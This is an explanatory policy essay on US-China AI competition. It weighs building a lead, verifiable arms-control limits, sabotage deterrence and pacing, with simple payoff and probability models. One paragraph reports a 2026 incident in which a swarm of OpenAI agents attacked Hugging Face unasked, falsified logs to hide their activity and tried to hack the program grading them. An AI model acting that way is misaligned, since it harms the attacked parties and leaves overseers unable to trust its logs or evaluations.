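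Supporters of the deals say that if the United States refuses, the Gulf states will turn to China, and that American operators will at least see some of what happens in their datacentres. The argument about China is weak while Huawei has so few chips to spare, and the one about oversight holds only if the contracts let operators monitor how the datacentres are used and refuse some uses. Boix's theory predicts roughly what has happened. He notes that even in the 1990s, when the United States had no rival, it supported most authoritarian governments in the Middle East because it valued their strategic position and feared their likely successors. Gulf money is now another motive for supporting them. Anthropic, which wants democracies to resist autocratic AI, accepted investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in 2025.

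### People inside China

The Chinese people have the least to gain directly from an American lead. China's nuclear weapons rule out coercion, and incentives have a poor record. In 1993 President Clinton made China's normal trade terms conditional on progress in human rights, including the release of political prisoners. A year later he renewed the terms and dropped the condition, although he acknowledged that China hadn't made enough progress. American companies wanted access to the market, and Beijing had correctly guessed that Washington would give in.

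Washington has never offered Beijing a similar exchange over chip controls. It withholds chips to slow Chinese AI, and would presumably continue to do so even if the camps in Xinjiang closed. When it did approve some sales, it asked for a share of the revenue. Tighter controls might reduce the computing power that the Party can use for surveillance, such as reading messages. But the state puts political security first, so ordinary users and businesses would probably run short of chips before the police did.

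An American lead could make repression in China worse. The Chinese Communist Party already describes many dissidents as tools of foreign powers, and a government that feared an AI-armed enemy would find the accusation more useful. A lead could also encourage reform. If the Chinese economy fell visibly behind, some officials might blame political control, as reformers in Moscow did in the 1980s. But Gorbachev wanted to save communism, and the Chinese leadership has closely studied his failure to do so.

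The best precedent for helping people inside a rival state didn't depend on superiority over that state. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted language on human rights in return for recognition of Europe's borders, when the two superpowers had roughly equal nuclear strength. Daniel Thomas's *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) describes how dissidents in Moscow, Prague and Warsaw then used the text against their own governments. Many went to prison, and communist rule in Eastern Europe took 14 years to fall.

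Outside governments can also help people get past censors and publicise what happens to them. The Uyghur-language service of Radio Free Asia, which Congress funds, was among the first to report the mass detentions in Xinjiang. The Trump administration moved to end Radio Free Asia's grant in March 2025, and the station stopped producing news that October.

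## Choosing a strategy when the answers are uncertain

Governments have to decide how fast AI should advance before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive or how much a lead in it will matter. Most of the debate is about four strategies. The democracies could build up their lead first, negotiate limits with China, threaten to sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence, or slow their own companies without giving up their whole lead. People often combine these strategies, and Amodei now supports parts of three.

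### Building a lead first

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would then use military superiority as pressure and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually give up competing with the democracies in return for the same benefits. Buchanan and Aschenbrenner add that a country with a large lead has time to stop and check that its systems are safe.

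This requires a lead large enough to make a nuclear-armed China give in, and the present lead of six to nine months is far too small. It also requires someone to use the lead for safety work, which is difficult because several competing companies share it. Amodei estimates, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic stopped for six months on its own, an American rival would overtake it before a Chinese company did. The country could use its lead for safety only if rules bound all the American companies, and the entente doesn't provide such rules.

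A growing lead could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. The larger and more lasting China expects the lead to be, the more reason it has to act early.

### A race that nobody wins

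Tegmark objects that the entente could end with the democracies owning machines they can't control. He proposes that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own AI companies, as they do on makers of medicines and aircraft. Neither would need to trust the other much, since a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten the Communist Party first. But the plan works only if both governments believe the danger is real.

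In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the library of open models, which nobody had asked them to attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Amodei writes that they also sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He fears that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it is better evidence that developers can't yet keep agents within their instructions than that agents could defeat a government.

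In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. A state races because it thinks superintelligence will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If that is true, a rival that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack first. A system powerful enough to defeat every army might also overpower its developers, especially if they hurried. And a government or company that controlled such a system would no longer need its citizens' consent, so a race meant to protect liberal democracy could destroy it.

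Their argument is strong against an all-out race to superintelligence. It is weaker against seeking a modest lead in systems that developers can control, because that goal doesn't assume a decisive advantage. Supporters of a race can also reply that if China will build superintelligence anyway, the risk of losing control exists whether or not America takes part.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose, with invented values, that a government rates the outcomes like this:

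| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 7 | 4 |

If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when 10p is greater than 7p + 4(1 − p), or when p is above about 57%. If the government thinks winning alone is worth 12 instead of 7, racing is better whatever the other side does. If instead it fears losing control, and rates winning alone at 5 and a race at 1, a 17% chance that the other side holds back is enough to make restraint the better choice.

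Statements about how much the winner gains therefore affect whether restraint is possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads. In one of its four cases, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. However, a laggard with few chips might be unable to sprint even if it were willing. Still, the result is a reason to tell Beijing about incidents like the one at Hugging Face, to which Amodei's September essay gives one sentence, compared with three paragraphs on chips.

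### Negotiating limits that inspectors can check

Amodei's September essay proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compares it to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles.

People who favour racing object mainly that China might sign an agreement and then cheat. The Soviet Union did that with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and secretly expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. Democracies would be more likely to comply, because their journalists, employees and courts can expose a violation, so an agreement without verification would restrain the democracies more than China.

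Arms-control treaties have usually dealt with this by restricting activities that the other side can observe. The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 test-ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. Satellites could count the missile launchers that SALT limited, but they can't detect improvements to software, and a datacentre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

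Chips and electricity are easier to count. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with cooling, draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and would be hard to hide from satellites and spies. A secret cluster of 10,000 would draw about 14 megawatts, no more than a large factory. Running at 40% of peak speed, it would take a little over six months to perform the 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI tentatively estimates were used to train GPT-5. A cheat could therefore reproduce the best model of mid-2025, but could not easily reproduce the best model of 2027.

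That margin would not last. If algorithmic efficiency continues to triple each year, in two years the hidden cluster will be able to do what takes nine times as much compute today. The treaty's limits would have to fall by the same factor to have the same effect, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Limits on the experiments that produce better algorithms would slow the efficiency gains, but they would be the hardest limits to check.

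*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that governments fund verification technology now, so that an agreement will be possible if it becomes necessary. It also recommends a larger lead over China, partly as leverage in negotiations. These two aims partly conflict, because China has little reason to accept limits that keep it in second place. It would probably ask for chips in return, and Amodei and most other supporters of a democratic lead would refuse.

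Other countries also have a stake in such an agreement. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a coalition of democracies is too narrow to manage them. It proposes a UN process on verification, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A UN body would have wider legitimacy, but it would still need access to datacentres in the United States and China, which either government could refuse.

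### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) offers a way to limit a rival that won't sign an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

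The threat has several stages. A state would first spy on the rival project. If it saw a dangerous advance, it could secretly corrupt the training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on the datacentre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. Because both sides know this, neither should think a bid for dominance is worth making. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose making the threat more stable by explaining the stages in advance and building datacentres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would notice it and respond. They also propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and competing with China in chips and drones.

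Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a government to attack first, over a research project whose importance it can only guess at. Jason Ross Arnold adds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies might miss a breakthrough in algorithms, in which case deterrence fails, or mistake ordinary progress for a breakthrough, which would start a needless conflict.

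In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that nuclear deterrence has also worked without precise red lines, and that AI companies are easy to spy on because thousands of people work in them. Spying does make a rival's progress easier to notice, but a spy with enough access to corrupt a model can probably also copy it. The country that is behind would often gain more from stealing the model, which closes the gap, than from sabotaging it, which only slows the leader.

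Sabotage may not slow its target much, either. If saboteurs succeed once every six months and each attack sets the target back two months, the target still advances at two-thirds of its normal speed. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Bombing datacentres would do more damage, but a nuclear power might treat it as an act of war. The threat of an attack is most believable when both sides expect a sudden and decisive acceleration, since only that would justify the risk. If AI progress remains gradual, an attack may never seem worth the risk.

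MAIM also does little for people who live under an authoritarian government. Even if it works, that government can keep using the AI it already has on its own citizens.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

Pacing doesn't require China's consent. Amodei's September plan, which would not halt training, has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same.

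Bauschard points out that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei warns that if they slow down more than that, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could overtake them, ignore the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and gain the means to dominate democracies militarily.

The second part of the essay, published on 30 November, proposes laws that would require risk assessments before companies train or use advanced models, independent tests with a government power to block unsafe models, and embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work, and has moved the start of training for its next model from November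 to January.

At today's speed, the waiting period would have only a moderate effect. If a company now needs four months to produce each generation of models, and all its work stopped during the wait, a 90-day wait would cut its pace to 57% of normal and a 60-day wait to 67%. In practice the company could keep working with the older model, so it would lose less. The wait would matter much more if recursive self-improvement greatly sped up development, because no company could complete more than about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day one, however fast the AI became. Amodei fairly compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

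How much this would shrink the lead depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy proven methods, and buy training data for less a few months later. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation closes about half of that gap.

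A simple formula gives the cost of a slowdown:

months of lead lost = length of the slowdown × cut in speed × (1 − share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress).

If American companies ran at half speed for a year and Chinese progress did not depend on theirs, they would lose six months of their lead, or nearly all of it. If half of Chinese progress depended on theirs, they would lose three months. The compute estimate gives a similar answer. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three months, so halving American compute would shorten the lead by about that much.

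ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes companies wait longer before releasing finished models. Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the lead might hold or even grow. The rule would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't slow the development of more capable models inside the companies, where Amodei thinks the greatest danger lies. The unreleased models would also be more valuable to thieves. If Anthropic is right that its new defences have cut the data available for distillation by 90% to 99%, holding models back adds less to the lead than it would have a year ago, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around those defences.

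Critics attack the plan from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complains in reactions collected by Freedom Bunker that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would control AI, and that large companies would be able to write the rules aimed at them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligence instead. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei acknowledges and that fear of China is therefore a weak reason to rule out a pause. He also doubts that audits will have any force, and says the evaluators have not received the full access they were promised.

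The evaluators' independence is also a problem. Banks have supervisors on their premises, as Amodei points out, but those supervisors work for the regulator. In Amodei's plan, the AI company would invite and contract the evaluators and could redact some of what they publish. The New Indian Express reports David Sacks's complaint that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. A government agency could employ the evaluators instead, but some companies would be reluctant to give officials that much access after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

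Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that slow its rivals, particularly before its planned stock-market listing. It still gives something up by delaying for six weeks. The delay also shows how little one company can do alone, as Google has released four frontier models since mid-October.

### When slowing down pays

Pacing is worth it if

fall in loss-of-control risk × harm of losing control > rise in the chance of a rival's lead × harm of that lead.

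Estimates of the first risk vary widely. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts the chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. The KU Leuven model uses a survey median of 15% for a catastrophe. If the risk is 15% and an extra year of safety work cuts it by a third, it falls by five percentage points. Amodei believes an extra year or two would reduce the risk greatly, but nobody has measured the effect.

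If a Chinese lead would be as bad as losing control of AI, reducing the chance of losing control by five percentage points justifies increasing the chance of a Chinese lead by up to five points. If a Chinese lead would be half as bad, the same reduction justifies an increase of up to ten points.

Much of the harm from a Chinese lead depends on its becoming lasting domination, which China could not easily achieve against an American nuclear deterrent. Suppose domination has a one in five chance of happening and would be as bad as losing control of superintelligence. Suppose also that a Chinese leader would be ten percentage points more likely than an American one to lose control, since few Chinese laboratories publish safety evaluations. A Chinese lead would then be 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 times as bad as a loss of control.

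| Assumptions | Fall in loss-of-control risk | Harm of a Chinese lead (loss of control = 1) | Largest rise worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal harms | 5 points | 1 | 5 points |
| A Chinese lead is half as bad | 5 points | 0.5 | 10 points |
| One-in-five chance of domination, worse Chinese safety | 5 points | 0.3 | 17 points |
| The same, but companies waste most of the extra time | 1 point | 0.3 | 3 points |

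The harm in the third column is how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one. If an American lead would also bring mass surveillance and unaccountable armies, that harm is smaller and slowing down is easier to justify. Someone in Taiwan might reasonably put the harm much higher than someone in Brazil would.

The other side of the inequality depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the best guess is that the United States will be seven months ahead when the decisive systems arrive, and the uncertainty around that guess follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months. China then has a 12% chance of being ahead, and each month of lead that the United States gives up raises this chance.

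| American lead given up | Chance that China is ahead | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | – |
| Six weeks | 18% | 5 points |
| Three months | 25% | 13 points |
| Six months | 43% | 31 points |

On these numbers, a six-week delay by every American company roughly breaks even if the harms are equal. A year at half speed that shortens the lead by three months is worthwhile only under the assumptions that make a Chinese lead 0.3 times as bad. If the same year shortens the lead by six months, it isn't worthwhile under any of the assumptions in the first table. The choice can therefore depend on whether Chinese companies are copying or advancing on their own, which researchers could measure better than they do now.

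The calculation also explains why Amodei wants both a slowdown and tighter export controls, a combination The New Indian Express sees as a contradiction. If better controls stretched the expected lead to ten months, giving up three of those months would raise China's chance of being ahead from 5% to 12%, a rise of seven percentage points instead of the 13 expected without better controls. But China may take the controls as proof that the slowdown is a trick.

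If China slowed down equally under an agreement, its chance of being ahead would not rise. Suppose there were a 30% chance that China cheated undetected, and that cheating raised its chance of being ahead by as much as if the United States alone slowed down for six months. The expected rise would then be about nine percentage points instead of 31. Even an imperfect treaty could therefore be better than slowing down alone, as long as the United States did not slow down much further because it trusted the treaty.

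Faster progress increases both the safety gained from a slowdown and the power lost by it. If AI soon does most AI research, developers have less time to find mistakes, so a delay is more valuable, but a small lead could also become a large one. If progress stays gradual, both effects are smaller. A forecast of early superintelligence is therefore not, by itself, a reason to go faster.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

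President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and he also called fear of AI a hoax. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Both statements put the value of winning near its maximum, where restraint is hardest under the trust calculation.

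Bessent does not object to companies slowing down on their own. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he holds OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face and says that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". But competitors that agree to limit their pace may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver. Legal liability, which Bessent and Sacks prefer, makes a company pay for damage after it happens. Liability works for an ordinary hack, but no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei fears.

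Beijing also criticized the proposal. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", but gives no source for the phrase. The state-owned Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The suspicion is understandable, since the proposal calls for tighter chip controls and would slow American companies only as far as their lead allows.

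The two governments had nevertheless reached some agreement on AI. In November 2024 they said that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be delegated to AI. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their statements about these plans, as reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

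The channel would be most useful when an AI system from one country attacks something in the other and the victim has to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones justify a warning. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. In his view, China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it less willing to cooperate.

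*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command of them. Trump and Xi were to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Just before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither the September statements nor Bessent's speech proposed any limit on how fast either country develops AI.
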